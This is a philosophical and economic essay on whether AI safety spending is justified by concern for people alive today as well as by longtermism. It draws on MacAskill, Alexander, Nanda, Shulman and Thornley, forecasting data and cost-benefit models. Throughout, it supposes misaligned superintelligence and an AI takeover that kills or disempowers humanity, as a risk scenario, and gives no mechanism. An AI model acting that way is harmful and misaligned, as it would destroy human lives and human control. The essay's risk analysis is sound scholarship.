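# AI Risk, Longtermism and the Present Generation: Where Concern for Living and for Future People Agrees and Where It Parts

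## What longtermism, near-term and existential risk mean here

AI safety is technical research and policy work aimed at keeping advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Much of it concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every field, and the possibility that such AI might be misaligned, pursuing goals its makers and users did not intend. Philosophers have often defended this work on the grounds that if a misaligned superintelligence wiped out humanity, the loss would include everyone who might otherwise have lived over the coming thousands or millions of years. Other writers think the appeal to distant generations is unnecessary, because the same event would kill the people alive today.

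The convergence claim is that AI safety deserves support however much or little weight one gives to future people. If it is true, longtermists and those who put present people first can work on AI safety without settling their dispute. Whether it is true depends a good deal on what "deserves support" means, and on how one defines several other terms that people on both sides use loosely.

### Longtermism, weak and strong

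The philosopher William MacAskill distinguished longtermism from strong longtermism in a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander's essay *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022). Longtermism holds that protecting future generations' interests is *a* key moral priority for people today, while strong longtermism holds that it is *the* key priority. MacAskill prefers to argue for the weaker view, partly because he is more confident of it and partly because he thinks the strong view would, at present, mostly recommend the same actions. Academic usage has settled on something close to the weaker view. In *Essays on Longtermism*, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) define longtermism in nearly the same words and contrast it with ordinary calls for long-term planning, which look decades or perhaps a century ahead.

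In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend a thesis about value in the most important decisions, such as how a society spends money that could go to any cause, or which career a person chooses. They take the far future to begin, say, 100 years after the decision. They argue that in these decisions, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and brings much larger benefits then than in the next hundred years. They also defend a separate thesis about what people ought to do. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, challenges the step from value to duty by rejecting the principle that high enough stakes make moral constraints and personal prerogatives insignificant.

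The argument is mostly arithmetic. Greaves and MacAskill's most restricted estimate, which assumes that humanity stays on Earth and that there are no conscious machines, is that about 10<sup>14</sup> people (100 trillion) are still to come. If someone lowers the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point (a probability of 10<sup>-8</sup>), the expected gain is 10<sup>14</sup> × 10<sup>-8</sup>, or a million lives. Their main estimate of the future population is ten billion times larger. Their benchmark for doing good in the near future is providing malaria nets, which saves a life for roughly $4,000. But the argument works only if a life that never begins is a loss, which many people deny.

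### Whose lives count

A choice made today can affect three groups: the roughly eight billion people alive now, future people who will exist whatever we do, and future people whose existence depends on what we choose.

On an impersonal view, all of them count. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes an impersonal principle as one about the quality and quantity of lives, not about what is good or bad for the people our acts affect. The standard example is total utilitarianism, which holds that the better outcome is the one with the larger sum of everyone's wellbeing, whoever they turn out to be. If a good future never happens, that is therefore a loss, even though nobody exists to suffer it.

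On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Nonidentity Problem* quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson's version, in which we favour "making people happy" and are neutral about "making happy people". Some defenders of such views count unborn people who will exist whatever we do. The narrow form counts only people alive now, and from here on "person-affecting view" without a qualifier means the narrow form. This form is the hardest test for the convergence claim, because a case for AI safety that rests only on people alive now does not depend on whether the unborn have moral claims.

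(Philosophers also use "narrow" and "wide" in other ways. For Greaves and MacAskill, a narrow view is one on which nobody can compare two outcomes that contain different people. Parfit (2017), in *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles*, defends a wide principle on which bringing someone into existence can benefit that person, and this lands much nearer to the impersonal view.)

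The non-identity problem is an objection to the compromise of counting only the living and those who will exist anyway. In *The Further Future*, Parfit imagines a community choosing between two energy policies, both completely safe for at least two centuries. The risky policy gives people a somewhat higher standard of living over that time. The community adopts it, and two hundred years later a catastrophe kills and injures thousands. Under the safe policy, people would have met different partners and conceived children at different moments, from different eggs and sperm, so the victims would never have existed. If their lives were worth living up to the disaster, the risky policy made none of them worse off, yet most people feel sure that the community chose wrongly.

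Decisions about AI would change who is conceived at least as much. Parfit asked how many of us could claim that we would still have been born if nobody had invented railways and motor cars, and a technology that changes where most people work would surely have the same effect. So after a few generations, the group of people who will exist whatever we do about AI includes hardly anyone. A person-affecting view that counts this group therefore differs little in practice from one that counts only the living.

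Many philosophers took the non-identity problem as a reason to give up the person-affecting view altogether. But the total view, an impersonal alternative, leads to what Parfit named the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. Each view has an implication that its critics find absurd, so the dispute is unlikely to be settled soon. This is much of the appeal of an argument for AI safety that does not depend on settling it.

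### Extinction, existential catastrophe, global catastrophe

Extinction means that no humans remain. Existential catastrophe is a broader term, which Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* defines, following the philosopher Toby Ord, as an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction and a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. It might also include disempowerment, which is humanity's lasting loss of control over its own future, and lock-in, where values, rulers or institutions become fixed for a very long time. Disempowerment and lock-in could happen with most people still alive.

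A global catastrophe, by contrast, depends on the death toll. Shulman and Thornley set the threshold at 5 billion deaths, whether or not humanity later recovers. Ord's estimates for nuclear war show how much the chances of the two kinds of catastrophe can differ. He puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next 100 years at about 5 per cent, but the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000, because a war from which humanity recovered, even after many millennia, would not count as existential. Shulman and Thornley assume that a full-scale war would kill at least 5 billion people, which would make it a global catastrophe. Someone who counts only the living therefore has reason to worry about the 5 per cent figure, while a longtermist has more reason to look at the 1 in 1,000.

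Near the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit illustrated the disagreement by comparing three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Everybody ranks them in that order, from best to worst. Parfit thought most people see the bigger difference between peace and the 99 per cent war, whereas he saw it between the 99 per cent war and the war that kills everyone. The table puts numbers on both views, assuming a present population of 8 billion, Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of 100 trillion future lives, and survivors who rebuild completely.

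| Outcome | Lives lost, counting only present people | Lives lost, counting everyone who might have lived |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | 0 | 0 |
| 99 per cent die | 7.92 billion | 7.92 billion |
| Everyone dies | 8 billion | about 100 trillion |

In the middle column, going from 99 to 100 per cent adds 80 million deaths, which is horrifying but only about 1 per cent more than the war had already killed. In the right-hand column, the same step is over 12,000 times as large as the step from peace to the 99 per cent war. This comparison assumes that the survivors of the 99 per cent war would rebuild civilisation. If they never could, that war would itself be an existential catastrophe, and on the impersonal view most of the difference between it and extinction would disappear.

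Ordinary opinion is closer to the middle column. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) surveyed 2,507 people from the British and American public and from British students. Respondents thought humanity should prevent its own extinction, but did not find extinction uniquely bad compared with a near-extinction that allowed recovery. More of them found extinction uniquely bad when asked about an animal species. That makes it hard to read the main result as a considered rejection of impersonal value. Perhaps the billions of deaths in the human case keep people from thinking about what comes after.

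Extinction can still matter on a person-affecting view because of the harm to people already alive. Greaves and MacAskill say that, in the spirit of such a view, premature extinction is "in itself at worst neutral", and "in itself" sets that harm aside. If humanity died out because everyone freely decided against having children, nobody would be worse off, but if an AI system killed everyone, eight billion people would lose the rest of their lives.

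### Two disputes under one label

People describe arguments about AI as "near-term versus long-term" when they have either of two disagreements in mind. One is the moral question just discussed, about which people count. The other concerns which AI harms deserve attention: those already happening, such as fraud and discrimination, or those that people fear from systems nobody has built yet. (Even there the date is only part of it, since the harms also differ in kind and in how certain they are.)

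Knowing whether someone cares about future people doesn't tell us which AI risks they focus on. Someone who cares only about people now alive can fear an AI takeover in ten years more than anything AI is doing today. A longtermist can work on present-day abuses because they think bad institutions built around AI now may last for centuries.

In Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, Matthew Yglesias notes that the self-described longtermists who worry about AI claim a significant chance of human extinction within 20 to 40 years. He argues that this factual claim is contentious, but that wanting to prevent extinction if the claim is true is not philosophically unusual. He compares the situation to discovering a malaria parasite likely to wipe out humanity within the lifetimes of people now alive. Whoever found it would need to persuade others that the parasite was real, but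 wouldn't need to change their moral philosophy.

Yglesias is right about what has to be proved, but his argument does not make the moral views equivalent. A danger can be near in time and still matter mostly for its effect on the far future. A longtermist might expect a takeover in 2035 that leaves no one alive. On the restricted estimate above, the deaths of people then living would account for less than a ten-thousandth of the loss this longtermist fears. For someone who fears the same event but counts only present people, those deaths are the whole loss. The two may well want the same laws but could disagree sharply over how much to give up for them.

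### The argument, premise by premise

Four premises lie behind the convergence claim:

1. The danger may arrive while people now alive are still living.
2. It would kill them or gravely harm them.
3. People can reduce it at a cost that the lives of those now living would justify on their own.
4. What best protects present people also best protects future people.

Alexander's essay is mainly about how soon the danger might come and how deadly it would be. Shulman and Thornley address cost, using standard cost-benefit analysis to argue that governments should do much more about catastrophic risk even if future generations do not matter at all. They also lend some support to premise 4, because they expect a policy based on that analysis to reduce existential risk almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. Alexander goes further and thinks longtermists and thoughtful short-termists rarely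 differ in practice.

In his reply, MacAskill doubted that the two camps agree on what is best to do. He called any such agreement fragile, liable to change as the work receives more money or as the evidence shifts. There is a general reason to share his caution: two different goals seldom have the same best means, and anyone who says they do should explain why. When Greaves and MacAskill consider whether malaria nets might also be the best way to improve the far future, they borrow the phrase "surprising and suspicious convergence". For Premise 4 there is a partial explanation, because a takeover that kills everyone is a single event that ends both present lives and the future. That explanation does not apply where AI leaves people alive, or where a future suits the present generation but fails later ones.

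Even if we grant all four premises, it matters which conclusion we draw. The mildest is that AI risk matters enough to warrant real effort for the sake of people alive today. Premises 1 to 3 are enough to support that conclusion.

The four premises do not establish the stronger conclusion that AI risk takes priority over other causes. A safety programme can be well worth its price and still save fewer living people per dollar than malaria nets do. Yglesias reports that Eli Lifland, a forecaster, tested arguments of this kind and concluded that existential risk takes priority only if one counts future people. Yglesias replies that the ranking is "a little bit fake", because most individuals can do very little about AI and can easily give money to global health. That fairly describes his own position as a columnist, but it is less helpful to a foundation deciding where to give a hundred million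 dollars.

The remaining conclusion, that both sides should do the same things about AI risk, depends on premise 4. People can agree on what to do about a risk without agreeing on its priority. Two officials might disagree about whether AI safety should get the next million dollars but agree completely on how to spend it. Or they might both put AI first but disagree about how long to delay superintelligence, because many people now alive could die during a delay that would barely affect future people.

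## The argument that AI threatens people now alive

*"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, which Scott Alexander posted in April 2022, is the best-known short version of the argument. It appeared on the forum of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them treated AI safety as a longtermist cause, and Alexander complained that they too often began their case for it by asking whether you should care about your descendants in the year 30,000 as much as you care about yourself. He thought this was an odd place to start, given that unaligned AI "might kill you and everyone you know". Someone who accepts that doesn't need an opinion about the year 30,000, and anyone who rejects it will at least be arguing about the right question, which is whether there is a high chance that we all die soon.

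Alexander argued that longtermism only "pretty rarely" leads to different conclusions from "thoughtful short-termism". He did not claim that longtermism is false, and he thought philosophers who believe it should say so. He could think of two kinds of project that a longtermist might fund and a short-termist would not: raising economic growth by a hundredth of a per cent a year, which compounds over centuries, and gradually changing a civilisation's values. But he saw few longtermists doing either, except where the work also had effects sooner. Most of them expected AI to end or transform civilisation within a hundred years and were trying to influence which happened, as a short-termist planning for the same hundred years would also do.

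Alexander had to invent a case to make the two sides disagree. Suppose you can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or take a 1 per cent chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people then alive. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives, so the short-termist is indifferent while the longtermist chooses the chance of preventing the war. He answers that nobody ever gets the chance to save a billion people from poverty with certainty. But he needed the billion people and the certainty only to produce an exact tie, and any donor choosing between AI safety and global health faces the same kind of choice on a smaller scale. What the donor should do depends on how much risk reduction a dollar buys, and Alexander's rough cost per life assumes that it buys a lot.

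Two months earlier, Neel Nanda, who had recently joined the AI company Anthropic, had made much the same argument in *Post 45* (Nanda, 2022). He said that most of what effective altruists recommend follows from either of two claims: that AI has at least a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, or that engineered or natural pandemics have at least a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so. (A 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths.) His own estimate for AI was probably 10 to 20 per cent, with high uncertainty. He wanted to use as few premises as possible because listeners might reject any extra one.

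Nanda is useful evidence for the convergence claim. He is highly sceptical of total utilitarianism, has some sympathy for person-affecting views, and gives people alive now more weight than people in the distant future, yet he works full-time on AI safety. He says these disagreements with his colleagues have basically no important implications for what he does. But he writes that the moral claims he sets aside may be much more important for readers who reject the two probabilities.

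A commenter under Alexander's essay argued that even if the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next 30 years were only one in a thousand, a longtermist would still think it among the most important problems in the world, because so many future lives depend on it. This is much less clear for a short-termist who discounts the future at 5 per cent a year. The same commenter found the published arguments for a high probability brittle, and admitted to relying on a feeling built up over years of work in the field. Another commenter, who often talked to newcomers, found that they accepted the basic ideas of longtermism more easily than the claim that AI might kill them personally. A third replied that nobody can sensibly decide to work on AI risk without accepting that factual claim, whatever they think about future people, and this seems right.

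Carl Shulman, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had already estimated the monetary value of reducing extinction risk in *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021). He noted that US agencies will spend up to $4 million to save one citizen's life, so saving all US citizens would be worth about $1,300 trillion. If the risk of extinction over the next century is one in six, Toby Ord's estimate for existential catastrophes of every kind, then cutting that risk by a hundredth of its size would be worth $1,300 trillion × 1/6 × 1/100, or about $2.2 trillion, in American lives alone, and Shulman thought it would cost far less.

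The argument does not depend on altruism towards the unborn, because the taxpayers who would pay for the work are among the people it protects. The argument also helped NASA get money to look for asteroids on course to hit the Earth. However, it treats every catastrophe that Ord counts as existential as if it would kill every American, and a death in 2100 as if it happened today.

*Talking about longtermism isn't very important* makes the appeal to self-interest more personal, claiming that even a fairly low estimate of AI risk could make AI the most likely cause of death for you and your family. For most people the estimate would have to be well above Nanda's 1 per cent, because heart disease and cancer each kill far more than one person in a hundred. But a 25-year-old in a rich country has only a few per cent chance of dying from any cause in the next twenty years. For someone that age,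 a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe over the same period would be a bigger danger than everything else combined.

### How soon

All of this assumes that the danger will come within the lifetimes of people now alive. Alexander took his dates from *Biological Anchors*, a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and 50 per cent by 2052. Transformative AI is, roughly, AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. From these dates Alexander concluded that anyone under about 50 might be killed by AI. Cotra's dates alone can't establish that, because she forecast when the technology would arrive, not whether it would be misaligned or kill anyone.

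Forecasters in 2026 disagree by decades, partly because they are forecasting different events. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, has a question about "weakly general" AI, meaning a single system that can pass a set of tests including a school-leaving exam and an old video game. In late July 2026 the forecast for this was August 2028, based on predictions from about 1,800 people. A harder question, about the "first general AI system", also requires, among other things, that the system can direct a robot to assemble a model car from instructions. The forecast for that was October 2032, based on predictions from about 1,900 people.

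An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. The AI Futures Project, a small AI forecasting group, estimated in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) that this horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. The evaluation organisation METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or seven more doublings, so at that pace AI would reach year-long tasks in the second half of 2028. It is far from certain that the pace will hold, and METR considers its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable. A system that can finish a year-long programming project half the time may also still be a long way from superintelligence.

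The slower forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record on earlier predictions). In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The institute's definition is much stricter than either of Metaculus's because it requires the AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

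Combining the experts' two answers gives roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050. So a slow forecast made in 2026, on a strict definition, is only a little later than the one Alexander relied on in 2022, and his premise about dates has held up well. But the forecasts don't estimate how likely AI is to kill people, and superintelligence might come some years after any of the systems they cover.

### What a later date does to the loss

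People alive today will gradually die of other causes, so the later an AI catastrophe comes, the fewer of them it will kill. The medium projection in the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* shows world population rising from about 8.3 billion in 2026 to 9.7 billion in 2050. At around 130 million births a year, a little over 3 billion of the people living in 2050 will have been born after 2026, which leaves about 6.6 billion who are alive now. The table gives this figure for three dates, along with the years of life that present people would lose and, on Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of 100 trillion, the future lives that would never happen.

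| If everyone dies in | People alive in 2026 who would still be living | Years of life they would lose, relative to a catastrophe in 2026 | Future lives lost, relative to a catastrophe in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 7.7 billion (93%) | about 80% | over 99.99% |
| 2050 | 6.6 billion (just under 80%) | about 55% | over 99.99% |
| 2075 | 4.1 billion (about 50%) | about 20% | over 99.99% |

These figures are rough, particularly the years of life. The total years of life left fall faster than the number of people because the survivors get older. The average person alive today has between 45 and 50 years left. By 2075 the youngest of today's people will be nearly 50, and the average survivor will have perhaps 20 years left. With half as many people, each having less than half as many years left on average, the total years at stake will be about a fifth of what they are now. The last column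 barely changes because the roughly six billion people born between now and 2075 are a tiny fraction of 100 trillion.

Shulman's estimate needs adjusting for the same reason. If the one-in-six risk is spread evenly over the century, on average only about half of today's population will still be alive when a catastrophe strikes. Counting only those people reduces his $2.2 trillion to somewhat over $1 trillion. The reduction matters little if the benefits exceed the costs by as much as he believes.

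For people now alive, the date of an AI catastrophe matters less than its probability. Moving the catastrophe from 2032, near the Metaculus date for general AI, to 2050, the date the expert panel gives, reduces the number of present people killed by about a sixth and the years they lose by a bit more than a third. Lowering the chance of catastrophe from 10 per cent to 1 per cent reduces the expected loss by nine-tenths. Unless they also discount future harms, people who reject the argument for AI safety because AI is decades away have a weaker objection than those who reject it because catastrophe is unlikely. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a death in 2050 counts for less than a third of a death now, and a death in 2075 for less than a tenth.

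Few people hold the narrow person-affecting view, and a small step away from it changes the figures in the table. In a discussion of *X-risk Mitigation Does Actually Require Longtermism*, one person pointed out that most of what longtermists do requires caring only about our grandchildren, or perhaps our great-grandchildren. If everyone born this century counts as much as those already alive, the loss does not shrink at all between now and 2075, because births more than replace deaths. That view is still far from the belief that trillions of future lives are at stake.

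### Why MacAskill calls the agreement fragile

MacAskill replied to Alexander in the same thread. He agreed that global catastrophic risk would be enormously important even if everyone cared only about the next twenty years, but he objected to recruiting people on that basis. He wrote that he gets nervous about any plan that promotes something other than what its supporters fundamentally care about, because circumstances change and a means that once served the goal may stop serving it. If you persuade people to eat less meat for their health, they may switch from beef to chicken, which is worse for animals because it takes many more chickens to produce the same amount of meat. Campaigners who turned environmentalists against nuclear power in the 1970s left them hostile to what MacAskill considers one of the best clean technologies we have.

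He thought the same could happen with AI if progress slowed for ten years and the risk came to seem remote. A longtermist would move on to the next-best way of helping future generations. People who had joined because they feared for their own lives would "just do whatever instead", and those who had warned of the risk would get a bad reputation.

Since 2022, AI has instead improved quickly, and more people have come to see the danger as urgent. According to *Longtermist causes is a tricky classification* (2023), AI risk and pandemic preparedness had by then grown a great deal as causes, and many of the people working on them were not significantly motivated by improving the long-term future. People with different values had come to share more priorities in practice. So Alexander was right that one can recruit people to AI safety without longtermism. MacAskill's prediction is still untested,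 because it was about what those people would do if AI slowed down. The table gives some reason to think he was too pessimistic, since a twenty-year delay would leave them with more than half of their original reason for caring. But people's concern isn't always proportional to expected losses, and those who joined because AI seemed like an emergency may well leave if it no longer does.

MacAskill also worried that people who don't care about the far future would want AI sooner if they learned that aligned AI could give them something like "a digital immortality of bliss" and thought the risk of misalignment was small by comparison. He said this view was already common in Silicon Valley. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen later put it bluntly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), writing that slowing AI down will lead to deaths. Nothing suggests that warnings about extinction turned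 Andreessen into an accelerationist, so his case doesn't confirm MacAskill's account of how people would come to this view. But it does show that concern for people alive today can lead to the reverse of what Alexander wanted, because Andreessen shares Alexander's moral premise and disagrees with him about the odds.

MacAskill's remaining worry was that appealing to people's fear of death would hide the ways the future could go badly without killing anyone. He thinks humanity could lose a large share of the future's expected value if it solves alignment and then uses AI to lock in poor values. A warning that AI might kill you gives you no reason to worry about a society that has poor values but lets you live comfortably to the end of your life.

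Others in the thread extended the point. A longtermist wants to reduce the risk permanently, because a catastrophe in 2300 would destroy nearly as much as one in 2030, whereas somebody who counts only the living cares about the risk only during their lifetimes. The longtermist also has more reason to build refuges where a few people could survive a pandemic, because the survivors might rebuild, even if they were a tiny share of the people now alive. A commenter who raised this difference thought that it matters much less for AI, presumably because a hostile superintelligence could find the refuges. Alexander's "pretty rarely" is a fair description as long as most of the danger is a takeover that kills everybody in the next few decades, but it becomes less accurate as other dangers make up more of the total.

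### What the message tests found

Alexander assumed that a threat to your own life is a more persuasive pitch than longtermism. MacAskill doubted this and cited Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to effective altruism, which had tested messages on the educated general public. He reported that longtermism and existential risk got similarly good reactions. Three messages did best. One was that the pandemic is a reason to prepare for risks that "could threaten humanity's long-term future". Another was that the odds of your children or grandchildren facing such a threat are uncomfortably high, and the third was about ensuring a good future for "our children's children" and their children.

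These results don't clearly favour longtermism over risk, as a commenter pointed out at the time. Two of the three messages are mainly about danger, and the third looks only a few generations ahead. MacAskill gave no sample sizes, and Rethink had not tested a message about AI risk. It had asked which of roughly ten dangers the government should prepare for, and AI came last, though MacAskill thought we could learn very little from this. The tests didn't support Alexander's preferred label either, since "existential risk" did a fair amount worse as a name for the danger than "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk".

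Two years later Rethink Priorities published a larger set of studies, *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism* (2024). Longtermism was consistently less popular than the alternatives, whereas people quite liked "global catastrophic risk reduction", whether they saw the term, a description of it, or both. They generally preferred specific causes such as AI safety and pandemic preparedness to broad ideas such as effective altruism or longtermism. The researchers described one of their pilot studies in a prediction-market question, *Would UK respondents like "effective altruism" or "Global catastrophic risk reduction" more?* In that pilot, about 1,200 respondents, weighted to match the British population on age, region, education, ethnicity, sex and vote at the 2024 election, rated each idea on a seven-point scale from strong dislike to strong liking.

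This evidence is better than what MacAskill had, and it supports the opposite conclusion. One of the researchers acknowledged that the wording may explain part of the gap. The description of longtermism was abstract and mentioned effects "hundreds or thousands of years away", while the description of catastrophic risk reduction named particular dangers. "Longtermism" also sounds like an ideology, and people may dislike it for that reason alone. However, effects thousands of years away distinguish longtermism from ordinary planning, so a description without them might be more popular but would not test the same idea.

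People can favour AI safety without acting on it. Nonzero's *The Case for Shorttermism* observes that nuclear war, engineered pandemics and similar threats could arrive within a decade or two, and so ought to alarm even people who never think about unborn generations, yet there is little sign that they do. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot connect stories about extinction with their own lives. The researchers tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern about AI rises when the message is about nearer harms, such as losing a job, damaged relationships or poor mental health. They work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they were looking for messages that campaigners can use. Even so, the result is awkward for Alexander,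 who recommended talking about AI killing you and everyone you know because it was immediate and personal. On this evidence, many people find unemployment more immediate and personal than extinction.

Critics have often said that extinction warnings distract the public from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read dramatic warnings remained just as concerned about present problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses, and throughout the experiments people worried more about those problems than about an existential catastrophe. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of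 attention to present ones.

So campaigners can warn about extinction without making people care less about other harms, but they shouldn't expect extinction to be what worries people most. This finding is about the general public, while Alexander and Nanda were mostly interested in a much smaller audience, people who might spend their careers on AI safety and would read the arguments for hours before deciding. MacAskill and Alexander mainly disagree about how long such people would stay in the field if the danger began to look remote, which a survey of first reactions can't measure.

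## What governments should spend if only people now alive count

Governments already pay to make their citizens' deaths less likely, and American agencies have a standard method for deciding how much to pay. Shulman and Thornley apply that method to catastrophes. They count only American deaths, and in one version only the deaths of Americans already alive, so their calculation directly tests whether the lives of present people justify the cost of reducing the risk of catastrophe.

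### The value of a statistical life

The method is based on what people will pay for a little more safety. Economists ask them, or look at how much extra workers earn in dangerous jobs and how much shoppers spend on smoke alarms and bike helmets. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $11.8 million, and on average one fewer of them would die this year. Economists call that total the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million as its main figure for 2021, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

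The $11.8 million figure applies to small risks spread over many people, and nobody would accept that sum in exchange for certain death. The risk to each citizen from a global catastrophe in any one decade is also fairly small. Shulman and Thornley add up Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and put the average American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next ten years at about 1 per cent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

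### A ten-year programme

They then cost a set of measures that the US government could take over a decade:

| Measure | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Pandemic preparedness, extending the Biden administration's 2023 budget request | $176.4 billion |
| A network to detect new pathogens in waterways and wastewater | $122.4 billion |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
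| Reducing the risk of nuclear war | up to $10 billion |
| AI safety research and AI governance | up to $10 billion |

The total is $319.6 billion, which they round up to $400 billion. The benefits come from the following steps.

1. The programme lowers the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by 0.1 percentage points.
2. A global catastrophe kills at least 5 billion people out of fewer than 9 billion. If everyone is equally exposed, each American's risk of death falls by at least 5/9 of 0.1 points, or about 0.055 points.
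3. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
4. At $7 million each, the lowest official figure, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. The government pays the whole cost at the start and gets the benefit only at the end of the decade. Discounting at 7 per cent a year, the highest rate that federal guidance recommends, gives $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07<sup>10</sup>, or $646 billion.
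6. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved belong to Americans who were already alive in 2025. Their share is about $517 billion.

So the programme's benefits exceed its cost even if nobody born after 2025 counts, though only by about 30 per cent. Shulman and Thornley think most of these inputs are too cautious and that a cut of 0.5 points is a better estimate. With that cut, the Department's main figure of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefits come to about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost. If only Americans already alive count, the benefits are still about 16 times the cost.

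Most of the difference between the two versions comes from the larger risk reduction, which multiplies the benefits by five. The higher value of life multiplies them by 1.7 and the lower discount rate by about 1.5. Economists have studied the value of life and discount rates for decades, but the size of the risk reduction is a judgement by two authors.

### The AI part on its own

Biological threats take about 94 per cent of the programme's money and AI only about 3 per cent, so the result for the whole package is weak evidence about AI. Shulman and Thornley do not test the AI part separately. The calculation here is not theirs, but it uses their cautious inputs. If cutting the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, then spending $10 billion breaks even if it lowers that risk by about 0.0015 points, or roughly one chance in 65,000 of preventing a catastrophe.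 Counting only Americans already alive raises the break-even reduction to about 0.0019 points.

Ord's estimate of 10 per cent over a century is a little over 1 per cent per decade. The AI spending would have to remove about 0.2 per cent of that risk to be worth its cost. The table shows what happens if the risk is lower.

| Risk of an AI catastrophe over the decade | Share of the risk that $10 billion must remove, counting only Americans now alive |
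|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 0.01% | 19% |
| 0.001% | cannot break even |

Someone who thinks the danger is a tenth of Ord's estimate should probably still support this spending. If the danger is a hundredth of his estimate, the money would have to remove a fifth of the danger to be worth spending, which is a lot to expect from $1 billion a year.

### How much would be best

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, looks for the best amount to spend on AI risk, rather than asking whether one programme is worth its price. Jones is an economist at Stanford. In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-off risk that AI kills everybody, and they should keep spending until another dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. His baseline assumes:

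- a 1 per cent chance of extinction, about ten years from now, if nobody spends anything;
- that money can remove at most half of this risk;
- that spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part;
- a value of $10 million for the life of an average American, and no value for future generations.

On these assumptions, if a country spends a total of *n* years' worth of GDP, the remaining risk is 0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)<sup>*n*</sup>. Jones concludes that the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk to 0.67 per cent. If the initial risk is only 0.5 per cent, the best annual spending falls to 8.3 per cent of GDP. If money can remove only a fifth of the risk, the best annual spending falls to 5.9 per cent.

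Jones also ran 10 million simulations, with the initial risk anywhere between 0 and 2 per cent and wide ranges for the other inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was zero in about a third of the runs, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it, and at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65 per cent of them. Counting one future generation the size of the present one raised his baseline result from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent of GDP. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that Jones was still giving these results in January 2026. By then, 1 per cent of American GDP was more than $310 billion a year, about 300 times what Shulman and Thornley set aside for AI.

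These percentages look too high on Jones's own figures. He calculates that removing all the removable risk would be worth about 60 per cent of one year's GDP, but spending 15.8 per cent a year for ten years costs 158 per cent and removes only two-thirds of that risk. The likely cause is a mismatch of units, since the model seems to measure spending as a share of ten years' income and the value of a life in single years of consumption. If both are measured in single years, the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, and in the baseline case the best amount to spend is nothing.

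This correction, which is not in the paper, weakens the conclusion less than one might expect, because Jones chose a low risk. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. With the correction, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4 per cent, and at a risk of 5 per cent the best amount is around 8 per cent of GDP a year. People who accept the researchers' median can therefore still defend very large budgets for the sake of people now alive. Those who put the risk at 1 per cent would have to assume that spending reduces it more effectively than in Jones's baseline.

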